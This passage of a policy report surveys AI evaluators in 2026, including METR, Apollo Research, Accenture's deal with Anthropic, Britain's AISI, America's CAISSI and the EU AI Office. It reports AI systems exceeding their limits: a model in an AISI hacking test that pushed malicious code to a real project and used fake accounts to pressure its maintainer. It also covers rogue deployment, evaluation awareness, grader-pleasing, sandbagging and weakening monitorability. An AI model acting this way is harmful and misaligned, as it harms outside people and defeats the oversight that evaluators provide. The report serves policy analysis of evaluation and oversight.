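METR has nevertheless published findings that the companies probably would not have wanted to advertise. It disagreed with Anthropic about whether newer models had crossed a warning threshold. After studying internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, it concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", running without human knowledge or permission, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation by the company. These findings are evidence that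 METR can criticise companies, but they don't show whether it has ever softened a criticism to keep its access.

AI companies and safety officials defend the personal ties by saying that the research community has always been small and that people from frontier companies are well suited to evaluating models. One critic of the essay compared this to financial regulation, where regulators often hire from Wall Street because few other people understand the business. The critic thought it fairer to criticise particular decisions than to infer bias from someone's friends or former employer.

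Barnes's account of recruitment supports this defence, since METR needs people who could otherwise work at the companies. But those who have worked there may still share their former colleagues' assumptions or hesitate to criticise friends. People recruited from doctoral programmes have fewer such ties, though they too may later want a job at a company they have evaluated.

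## Specialist firms and consultancies that evaluate models

METR mainly studies whether people could lose control of AI agents. Other private evaluators specialise in different dangers. Apollo Research, a company, tests for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. Irregular, also a company, covers hacking, and SecureBio, a nonprofit, covers biology. In September 2026, Accenture, a consultancy far larger than any of them, entered the field through an agreement with Anthropic.

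### Specialists in one danger

Apollo Research started in 2023 under a fiscal sponsor, an established nonprofit that takes legal and financial responsibility for a new project. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* records an early grant. Apollo's *About Apollo* reports that by 2025 it was running evaluations for all the major AI companies. A job advertisement from around the end of that year, *Apollo Research AI safety evals is hiring across evals*, describes a new round of tests every couple of weeks. Apollo is therefore a standing evaluation group, although it had only 15 to 20 staff in January 2026.

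One of Apollo Research's joint studies with OpenAI examined how models change during reinforcement learning. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), as training went on, models could increasingly favour the preferences of whatever graded their attempts over the user's instructions or the stated wishes of OpenAI's leadership. Such a model might behave well in any test where it expects a grader to reward good behaviour. An evaluator who saw only the finished model could not have seen this tendency grow, which helps explain why Apollo has since agreed to work inside OpenAI.

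In January 2026, Apollo left its sponsor and became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' interests. Apollo Research (2026) said that demand for its work was growing quickly and a nonprofit would struggle to meet it. Investors led by the venture capital firm 50Y funded a product arm. Its product, Watcher, monitors coding agents in real time, according to *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026). Philanthropy still pays for part of Apollo's governance and research.

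Apollo reserved board seats for "mission directors" to protect its purpose from commercial pressure. These directors are independent of the company and its funders and are allowed to put the mission first. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Mission directors will hold a third of the seats (one on a board of three, or two on a board of six), so the other directors could outvote them. Apollo says it is working on further safeguards.

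SecureBio wrote the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well a model can work out what went wrong in a complex laboratory procedure. Many questions include images and rely on practical knowledge that virologists rarely write down. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* notes that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. A model can therefore beat a typical expert with a score that looks low, though answering questions about experiments is easier than carrying them out.

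Scores also depend on the format of the questions. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* examined three developers' reports from spring 2025, which used two versions of SecureBio's virology questions, one where the model picked a single answer and one where it could pick several. If the single-answer version had four options, guessing would score 25%. If the other version had five statements and any combination of them could be correct, guessing would score about 3% (1 in 32). A score of 30% would then be barely better than guessing in the first version but about ten times the guessing rate in the second.

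SecureBio supplied four of the 12 tests in those reports, if the two formats count separately. It has also tested models without their usual safeguards, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*.

Irregular's background is in computer security. Other evaluators cover narrower subjects or combine evaluation with different work. Apart Research, a nonprofit, studies harmful manipulation by AI and also runs weekend research events and fellowships, according to its *About* page. Transluce, another nonprofit, makes Docent, a tool for analysing what AI agents did. Scale AI, a data company, agreed to test models for the American government's AI safety institute.

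### Accenture's agreement with Anthropic

Consultancies had already written some of the developers' tests. Deloitte supplied questions on bioweapons knowledge for one of the spring 2025 reports, and Faculty, a British AI firm, built short computational biology tasks with Anthropic. Faculty is now Accenture's specialist AI business and will lead the new partnership.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) describes a much larger role, in which Accenture's evaluators will work inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's. They will try to make models misbehave, check whether the models behave as Anthropic intends, and test safeguards. Anthropic values Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI, which a small research group is less likely to have.

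Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. That averages at least $200 million a year each, more than twice the £66 million in annual funding that Britain's AISI reported.

Staff numbers allow a rough comparison with the specialists. If one evaluator costs $500,000 a year, including salary, computing and overheads, Apollo's 20 staff would cost $10 million a year. Accenture's $200 million share alone would pay for 400 people, about as many as the few hundred that Brundage and colleagues estimate for all specialised nonprofits and government institutes. Heavy spending on computing would reduce the number of people Accenture's share could pay for.

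But "building capacity" could mean hiring, training, computing, software or buying smaller firms, and the headline figure does not show how much will go to each. It is also unclear how Anthropic will divide its $1 billion between Accenture and others. The companies "expect" to invest these sums, which is weaker than a binding commitment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names METR and SecureBio as evaluators and mentions early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings.

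Accenture's other business with Anthropic is a more serious difficulty. In December 2025, the two companies set up a joint business group to help other companies adopt Claude, with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If Accenture's evaluators found a serious danger in Claude, publishing the finding could hurt their colleagues' sales.

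In October, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture has so many other clients that it could probably survive losing Anthropic's business, while a small evaluator might not. But even a financially secure firm can have a strong reason to protect a profitable partnership.

### The problem of the paying client

On the day of the Accenture announcement, the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators, published an open letter with stricter conditions, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). These would bar frontier companies from owning or governing their evaluators, having other significant business with them, or making payment depend on the findings. Evaluators would have full editorial control. They would have to disclose and reduce conflicts of interest, and publish their methods, the nature of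 their access and the terms of the work. Each company would take in several evaluators with different expertise and let them report disagreements with each other or with its staff.

Accenture appears not to meet the condition on other business. Apollo could eventually have the same problem, because it is offering its monitoring product, Watcher, first to companies at the forefront of building or using AI agents. If a developer it evaluates became a major Watcher customer, Apollo would have a second source of income to protect. METR avoids this problem by refusing money from AI companies.

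Apollo Research generally charges its clients the market rate, arguing that evaluators deserve fair pay, as in more established industries. Under *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), however, the company refuses payment that depends on the outcome and takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Anyone with a financial interest in a client stays out of that client's evaluation.

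These rules deal with the current contract better than with the hope of repeat business, because a developer can pay the full fee for a critical report and then hire a different evaluator next time. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) also treats the hope of repeat business as a conflict of interest.

Transluce founded and chairs the forum, whose general standard for outside evaluations, AEF-1, dates to December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the standard's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. An evaluator could therefore be negotiating a well-paid job with a company while testing its models. Bak-Coleman adds that donors to evaluators can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and that no such standard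 can remove evaluators' fear of losing access to future models.

An earlier essay, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), traced ties among the forum's twelve members, their funders and the AI industry. For example, a METR board member had also been a founding adviser to Transluce. Such ties are weak evidence of bias, since a small field will have many of them, but they make it harder to treat the members' judgments as independent of one another.

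Pooled funding would make evaluators less dependent on any single client. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund. If five companies contributed equally, one that disliked a report could withdraw a fifth of the fund, but it could not cut off the evaluator that wrote it. The evaluators' independence would also depend on who chooses them. The proposal has the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own association, start the fund. If the Forum also chose the evaluators, they would have to please the companies as a group.

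Anthropic thinks pooled or government money would be better than direct payment, according to Stanciuc, but it is paying Accenture directly because neither source exists yet.

Besides the problem of payment, developers control access to their models and sometimes the publication of results. Scale AI's *First Independent Model Evaluator for the USAISI* explains that, under the company's arrangement with the American institute, developers could take the tests and then choose whether to share the results. This may encourage companies to volunteer, but it also lets them keep bad results private. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that government institutes negotiate access on evaluators' behalf, which would also let officials see the contracts.

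### Matching tests to the people who write them

Thurnherr and colleagues wrote their paper to help governments decide who should develop each evaluation. They compare four approaches.

| Who develops the test | Main advantages | Main disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| A government institute | Security, independence and access to classified information | High cost; does little to build up other evaluators |
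| A government institute with contractors | Specialist skills, with government oversight and access to classified information | High cost and extra coordination |
| Outside groups funded by governments or AI companies | Freedom to experiment; more groups that can repeat each other's work | Less quality control and public accountability |
| The AI company | Deep expertise at a lower cost | Conflict of interest and less oversight |

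The paper states that there are nine criteria for choosing among them but numbers only eight. Four concern the risk: the expertise it requires, the secrecy of the information, the urgency of the test, and whether developers have good incentives to prevent the harm. The other four concern the method: the model access it requires, its cost, the technical skills it requires, and how easily a public body could verify that the test works. The worked examples also consider how uncertain the risk is and how standardised the methods are, either of which could be the missing criterion.

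Governments would first rule out anyone who lacks the skills, money, clearance or access for a particular test. They would then weigh speed against independence in choosing among the rest. If the best-qualified developer had a conflict of interest, governments would ask whether a public body could detect a bad test, and how long it would take to do so.

Testing whether a model can give detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons may require classified information and deep access to the model, so Thurnherr and colleagues assign this work to government institutes. Studying whether a model helps people use unclassified biological knowledge requires subject experts but not classified information, so they recommend funding several outside groups and possibly requiring AI companies to develop tests that others can verify. They recommend the same for hacking tests that use only a model's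 ordinary inputs and outputs, since many security experts work outside government. By this reasoning, private evaluators such as SecureBio and Irregular are well suited to much of the work, but not to its most secret parts.

Thurnherr and colleagues also argue for a market in evaluations. Competition could improve quality, and a variety of evaluators would reduce the damage if a government institute lost its funding. To get such a market started, governments could accredit evaluators, publish clear guidance and temporarily take on some of their legal liability. (One of the paper's 15 authors worked at Apollo and another at SecureBio, both of which could benefit from these measures.)

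Competition among evaluators improves quality only if buyers want quality. A developer that wants to release a model quickly may prefer the fastest or most lenient evaluator, and outsiders may not notice the difference. Accreditation could set a minimum standard, but developers who choose and pay their evaluators would still favor those who cause the least trouble. The argument for a market is much stronger if someone other than the developer chooses the evaluator.

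### The audits Illinois will require

From 2028, an Illinois law, SB 315, will guarantee some audit work every year, whereas voluntary demand can disappear when a company changes its mind. The law's central provision, quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, requires a large frontier developer to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance". The audit covers the law's requirements, which include publishing a framework that explains how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks.

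This wording creates demand for people who can check a company's compliance, but it does not require them to test a model. The EU's code of practice creates demand for testers, because companies that sign it must have qualified, independent outsiders conduct model evaluations. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents a workshop that the EU's AI Office held on what "qualified" and "independent" should mean.

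Compliance auditing and model testing need overlapping but different skills. If a developer promises to test every model for hacking ability before release, an auditor with an accounting background could check the test date, interview the staff involved and confirm that the right manager approved the result. Large firms already sell similar services, and EY's *AI assessments* advertises reviews of AI for governance, compliance and performance. But a company can run every promised test on time and still run it badly, as Anthropic did when it left basic elicitation techniques out of some evaluations. Someone who had never evaluated a model might not have noticed the omission.

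Conversely, an expert in eliciting a model's abilities may know little about company records or what counts as legal proof. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* corrected people who thought METR was an auditor, explaining that METR had not meant to claim it had audited anything. The Frontier Model Forum treats a review of a company's whole safety argument as a separate kind of assessment, and wants reviewers to have both expertise in the specific danger and experience with structured safety arguments. It also warns that a system may not work in practice as the documents say it should. A useful audit would probably need both auditors and evaluators, and a consultancy that owns a specialist firm could supply both.

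Under the law, the developer also still hires and pays its auditor. The market for these audits may be fairly small. If the law covered ten developers, there would be ten compulsory audits a year, and an auditor with three of those clients would lose a third of this work by upsetting one of them. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. For example, a company could pass a weak compliance audit and advertise the result even though nobody had checked the quality of its tests.

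### Whether new money creates new evaluators

Even with $1 billion to spend, developing new evaluators of frontier models takes time. In the short run, Accenture and Anthropic can hire experienced staff from evaluators, universities and AI companies, or buy firms that already employ them. More than a year before the Accenture agreement, Faculty was already building biology tests with Anthropic, so some of the partnership's expertise existed before the money.

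Moving experts between employers can still be useful. An engineer who spends most of the week raising money or repairing old software might test more models at a firm with a larger budget. But METR already has trouble matching companies' salaries, and another rich employer would make this harder. Going by the January figures, if Accenture hired ten people from Apollo, it would gain a modest team and Apollo would lose at least half its staff. Developers would have fewer evaluators to choose from, and more of the field's experts would work for a firm that also sells services built on Claude.

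Firms can build expertise over five years if they spend money on training. Security testers could learn how to elicit a model's abilities, and biologists could learn to write good test questions. More than 8,700 people have tried AI safety research at Apart Research's weekend events, but just over 100 have received extended training through its fellowship. Accenture's plan to train 30,000 staff to use Claude adds little to this expertise by itself, because using a model well is a different skill from finding its dangerous abilities.

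New evaluators also need experienced people to check their work, which limits how quickly a team can grow. If each experienced evaluator can supervise two beginners for a year, a team of 20 can train 40 people a year, whatever its budget. Headcounts across the field will therefore be a better guide than Accenture's spending to whether its investment has added evaluators. It probably has if Accenture's team grows while Apollo, SecureBio and METR keep their staff. If those three shrink as Accenture's team grows, much of the money will have gone on moving existing evaluators between employers.

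## Government institutes in Britain, the United States and the European Union

Private evaluators depend on developers for access and often for money, but a government body can pay its own staff, use secret intelligence and, if the law allows, order a company to cooperate. Three public bodies evaluate frontier models: Britain's AISI, the US Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, called CAISI until the autumn of 2026), and the European Commission's AI Office.

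| | Britain's AISI | America's CAISSI | European AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Over 100 technical staff | Very small, with no permanent leader in November 2026 | More than 125 in 2025, across all its duties |
| Money | £66 million a year, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | $10 million a year | A €9 million tender for outside help with AI safety |
| Power over developers | None | None | Can demand information and access, restrict a model and seek fines |
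| Access to models | Before release, if the developer agrees | Before release, if the developer agrees | By legal order, mainly after release |
| Main risks | Hacking, chemical and biological misuse, loss of control, manipulation, weak safeguards | Hacking, biological and chemical weapons, foreign models | Hacking, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, manipulation |
| Publication | Regular reports on methods and results | Guidance continues, but reports on models stopped in 2026 | Rules and guidance; the law protects companies' confidential information |

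### How Britain built a technical staff

An early version of AISI's website listed just over 30 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. By June 2026 it had more than 100. AISI describes itself as a start-up inside the government, and it recruited its leaders from both industry and government. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, used to lead OpenAI's governance team and also advises the prime minister on AI. Adam Beaumont, who was interim director in June, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. By late November, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell were directors, according to their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

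Hiring from the companies gives AISI people who know how developers build models, but it also creates the kind of personal ties that critics attack METR for. Unlike METR, AISI has public money and a secure place in the government. It also has priority access to a national computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion, and it has over £15 million for grants to other researchers.

Computing power affects what AISI can find out. In July 2026, it warned that low-budget tests can understate a model's hacking ability and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A group that gave Mythos Preview only a tenth of the tokens AISI did might have concluded that the model was much less dangerous.

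The British government promised AISI another £120 million in October 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Spread over three years, this would raise AISI's annual funding by about 60%. The same package included £100 million for a national laboratory that will use AI to guard against biological threats.

### What AISI can test that private groups cannot

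AISI's clearest advantage is access to secret information. AISI argues that state-backed evaluators can use the government's knowledge of national security threats to design their tests. For example, if intelligence officers know that one step in making a weapon has defeated most groups that tried it, a government evaluator can test whether a model helps with that step. A private evaluator without security clearance would have to guess which step matters, and could not safely publish the question even if it guessed correctly.

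AISI also tests models before release and with their safeguards off, which is less distinctive, since METR has studied unreleased models and SecureBio has worked without the usual safeguards. But AISI can do this across more subjects at once. When a quick automated test gives a worrying result, AISI plans to move to closer manual testing, and then to full expert probing or an uplift study if the concern remains. A small specialist firm would rarely have the staff for all these stages in several fields.

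Repeated access also lets AISI follow trends that developers may not see in their own models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) used AISI's pre-release tests to track how easily a monitor could catch a misbehaving AI agent. They found that many of the properties that make this possible were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

AISI does not certify models as safe, because it considers the science too immature. It also cannot require developers to let it test their models. In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time the company had bypassed the institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). Only American organisations initially had access to the model. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend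 access to partners abroad.

That summer, the American government had temporarily banned exports of an earlier generation of the model. AISI's access may therefore depend on Washington as well as on the developer's goodwill, and a larger British budget would not change that. The gap in access was brief and limited to one developer. AISI tested OpenAI's Astra at around the same time and later tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's next model, Mythos 5.2.

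### An accident during testing

Testing dangerous abilities can itself cause harm. In July 2026, AISI discovered that models had acted against real people during its hacking tests. AISI had given Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag challenge on a simulated network. The usual safeguards against hacking were off, and AISI had deliberately left the internet connected, as it normally did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the limits of the test in 9 of 43 runs.

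In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) found that this caused no real-world harm but treated it as a serious incident. It published a report, improved the isolation and monitoring of its tests, and no longer connects models to the internet by default.

AISI and Anthropic then investigated separately. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Anthropic might have trained the newer models better, or the models might have detected that they were being tested.

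### What a good result means when the model suspects a test

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. The model may have acted as it would have anyway, so the finding doesn't show that it behaved well only because it suspected a test. But evaluators want to know how a model behaves when it believes its actions have real consequences, and a test like this contains very few such cases.

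Suppose an evaluator runs 500 trials and sees no bad behaviour. If all 500 are good evidence about ordinary use, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the true rate of bad behaviour is below about 0.6%. But suppose the model classifies 96% of the trials as likely tests and would always behave well in those. Only the other 20 trials are informative, so the evaluator can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 14%. Running more trials of the same kind would be inefficient, since 24 out of every 25 would add nothing.

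Even those 20 trials could mislead. A model may suspect that it is being tested without writing this down, and the situations that arouse no suspicion may be the ones with the least opportunity to do harm. Bad behaviour in a test is usually more informative than good behaviour, because there is little reason to trust a model unobserved if it misbehaves when it thinks someone is watching. The exception is when a model thinks nothing in the test is real, because it might then attack a computer it would otherwise leave alone.

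*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes another way that Anthropic has measured awareness. An AI investigator examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during simulated conversations, and a second model scored its findings. In 43% of the transcripts, Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and this appeared to affect a concrete choice. The figure was 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. AISI's 96% comes from a different test and measures whether a model considered the possibility that it was being tested, which is much weaker than acting on it.

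The essay mainly criticises Anthropic for reporting how often the model was aware but saying little about whether awareness made its behaviour better or worse, or by how much. The effect on behaviour is more useful to know than the frequency, because awareness matters little if a model behaves equally well whether or not it suspects a test, but if it behaves much worse when it suspects nothing, its good test results are nearly worthless.

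Evaluators can try to measure how a model's behavior changes when it suspects a test by making tests look more like ordinary work, or by comparing runs in which the model does and does not suspect one. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends that developers keep models' written reasoning readable, since much of what researchers know about models underperforming on purpose comes from reading it. It also warns that developers have used models to debug the software that tests them, which could let an untrustworthy model sabotage its own evaluation.

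AISI acknowledges that evaluation awareness limits its findings. In earlier tests, Mythos Preview continued with sabotage about twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6, while Opus 4.7 did not appear to have this problem. AISI cautioned that it had tested only a limited number of scenarios and called for more research into detecting and reducing evaluation awareness.

### The American centre's three names

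The American body began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, under an executive order by President Biden. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026), Jake Taylor, one of the institute's founders, credits it with bringing together more than 200 organisations to work on subjects such as defence against biological threats. But he thinks it should have placed evaluators inside the leading AI companies, which it had neither the money nor the access to do.

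In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its purpose also became more commercial. The center's aims in a March 2026 presentation by NIST (2026) included spreading AI through the American economy, supporting the use of American AI abroad and tracking competition with China, as well as secure deployment.

The centre still tested models. By June 2026, it had new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allowed testing before and after release, and it had renegotiated its earlier agreements to match the Commerce Secretary's directions, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

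The centre took its third name in the autumn. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence, so the name does not mean that the centre tests only systems more capable than people. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its official remit is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of abilities that could threaten national security. It concentrates on "demonstrable risks", such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons. It also looks for hidden weaknesses and foreign influence in systems built by America's adversaries.

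Under the same remit, CAISI must oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. This can conflict with its evaluation work, because a public report that an American model was dangerous could strengthen the case for foreign regulation, while a critical report on a Chinese model would not. One of the assessments on its official page covers GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. A single example does not show that CAISI treats American companies more gently, but outsiders can check for such a bias only if it publishes its results for both American and Chinese models.

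### Closer to the White House, with fewer public reports

In November 2026, the Associated Press reported that officials had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office. The story, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, relied on two former government officials who did not want to be named. CAISSI formally remained part of the Commerce Department, with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. The administration had hired and fired one director within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The head of NIST was serving as acting director.

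Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described a related plan in October, citing The Information. Three senior CAISSI officials would report to Michael Kratsios, who leads the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official said problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to White House decision-making on AI.

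Some critics fear that politics could now influence judgments about hacking and biological weapons, and that officials might change or play down findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, argued for leaving such work to nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. Others thought closer ties to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

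A centre with $10 million a year and no permanent leader may need a powerful sponsor, and a warning about a dangerous model is more useful if it reaches someone who can act on it. But the sponsor also has political reasons to prefer some findings to others. The Associated Press did not report that anyone had changed a result.

CAISSI has stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems perform, which makes such changes harder to detect. In August, members of Congress began asking why it had stopped. The White House did not answer the Associated Press' specific questions about the centre. CAISSI's draft guidance for uplift studies is still public, and NIST is collecting comments on it until February 2027.

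### A framework the public cannot read

The most secret American evaluation work happens outside CAISI. In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks national security agencies to create a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. A model that reaches a secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks participating developers for access to it for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

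The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency, which specialises in codes and electronic intelligence, both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. If the test is badly designed, no qualified outsider can notice. The order also gives no public criteria for choosing trusted partners, so a rejected company cannot tell whether the government had a good reason.

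The Federation proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the evaluations. These centres already have secure buildings and work with the agencies concerned, and they do not depend on developers for money because their contracts restrict outside work. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The checks would add time and cost but would not require publishing secrets. However, the reviewers would depend on the government instead, so they would be better at catching technical mistakes than at resisting political pressure.

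Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that wants the review framework made public, requested the records and sued. In September the government released 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found nearly everything of substance blacked out. The nonprofit's lead lawyer, Deana El-Mallawany, argued that criteria known only to powerful officials and companies invite corruption and abuse, as well as mistakes that openness could prevent. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported that the lawsuit alleges the framework could hide corruption, but the allegation is not evidence that it has.

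The main argument for keeping evaluations secret is that publishing a test shows an adversary what to evade. Taylor wants CAISSI to publish some evaluations alongside the classified ones, and responds that the government protects its own systems with publicly known encryption methods, which people trust because experts could examine them.

The comparison only partly works. A good encryption method stays secure when everyone knows it, because its security depends on a secret key. But a test of an AI model can lose its value once the tasks are public, since a developer could train the model on them. A hacking test might also reveal unfixed weaknesses that the government knows about. These are good reasons to keep the tasks secret, but much weaker reasons to hide who makes the decision, what a company can do if it disagrees, or how the government chooses trusted partners.

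### The European Union's powers since August 2026

The EU has the strongest legal powers of the three. Its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations.

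The AI Office can first ask a developer for documents and information. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer is obeying the law, the Office can evaluate the model. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission can demand access through an API or by deeper technical means, including the source code, but must explain the legal basis and purpose of the demand.

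If the Commission finds a problem, it can require the developer to comply with the Act or reduce the risk, and it can restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. It can also fine a developer for refusing access to a model.

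The EU AI Act does not require the AI Office to test every model before release, and developers do not need the Office's approval to release one. The Act also generally exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. The Office may therefore have its strongest powers when the public already has the model. AISI often sees a model earlier, but it can only make requests of developers.

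Developers still do much of the routine evaluation. The EU's code of practice requires them to run rigorous tests and set safety margins that allow for uncertainty. Apollo Research (2026) notes that the code also requires elicitation methods that minimise the risk of a model deceiving its testers, for example by deliberately doing badly. Developers may find this requirement hard to meet if their model suspects in most cases that it is being tested, so the AI Office will need staff who can judge whether a developer has made a serious attempt.

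### How far the AI Office relies on contractors

The Commission counted more than 125 people at the AI Office in 2025, but they included lawyers, economists and policy specialists, and the Office also promotes the development and use of AI. That year the Office bought some of its technical help through a tender worth about €9 million. Five of the tender's six parts covered particular risks: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, loss of control, harmful manipulation and wider effects on society. The sixth was for software to test AI agents. METR advises the Office on loss of control.

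The Act also allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. The Office therefore relies on outsiders to analyse risks and build tests, and may also rely on them to run the tests. The tender alone does not show how much the Office's own staff can do.

Contractors give the Office specialists it might take years to recruit. But an evaluator that hopes for early access to a company's next model may hesitate to produce evidence for a €600 million fine against that company. The Office could reduce this risk by keeping evaluators' names confidential or by choosing groups that have no other business with the company, though choosing only such groups would shrink an already small pool. It also needs enough in-house expertise to spot a bad test.

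### Joint tests by the international network

All three bodies, or their predecessors, helped found an international network of government institutes in November 2024, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members have run joint tests to compare their methods and share work that none could easily do alone.

In one test led by Singapore, members including Britain and the EU examined two openly available models in ten languages, from English and Mandarin to Telugu and Kiswahili. They translated more than 6,000 prompts on subjects such as privacy, violent crime and attempts to get around safeguards. Both people and a language model judged the answers.

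The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. A model that reliably refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language. The language model used as a judge was also less reliable in some languages, so an evaluator who used only automatic marking could miss failures in those languages. Checking the judge's marks requires fluent speakers of every language tested, which is easier for ten governments than for one company's evaluation team.

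The test was less demanding in other ways, because anyone could download the two models and the members did not have to negotiate access or protect a developer's secrets. Taking part gave no member a right to test other models. The network can improve methods and spread skills, but it cannot obtain an unreleased model if the developer refuses to share it.

### Legal authority and technical capacity

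AISI has the most technical capacity of the three but no authority. When a developer cooperates, AISI can start quickly with its own staff, tests and computing power. When Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1, AISI could not require the company to do so. It has some informal influence, since a company that avoids a respected tester may attract bad publicity, but this influence is strongest over companies that already care about their reputation for safety.

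The AI Office, by contrast, can threaten a fine large enough to matter to any frontier developer, but it has to prove a breach. A company with hundreds of experts could argue that an evaluator used the wrong settings or misunderstood the model. The Office would then need its own staff or contractors to defend the result in detail, possibly in court. Without them, it might limit itself to breaches that are easy to prove, such as missing documents, and avoid the harder question of whether a model is dangerous.

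The United States is harder to compare with Britain and the EU because its power and expertise are spread across different parts of the government. CAISI has little money and cannot compel developers to do anything. But the government stopped exports of one company's models over the summer, and the National Security Agency has far more experience of hacking than any other evaluator discussed here. The president has asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and the administration has not said how it will check compliance. The United States may therefore have more capacity than either Britain or the EU, but the public has less chance of learning what its evaluators find.

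More funding could strengthen AISI or CAISI fairly quickly, though new evaluators take time to train. Giving either institute legal powers would require legislation. The EU has already passed its law and mainly needs to recruit, but it is competing with AISI, METR and the developers for the same small group of experts.

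## Outside testing before release in 2026

Governments and private groups have to do most outside tests of an unreleased model between the day the developer shares it and the day it goes on sale. Axios reported in July 2026 that testers can now have days instead of weeks, on a shared and capped connection.

### How long testers get

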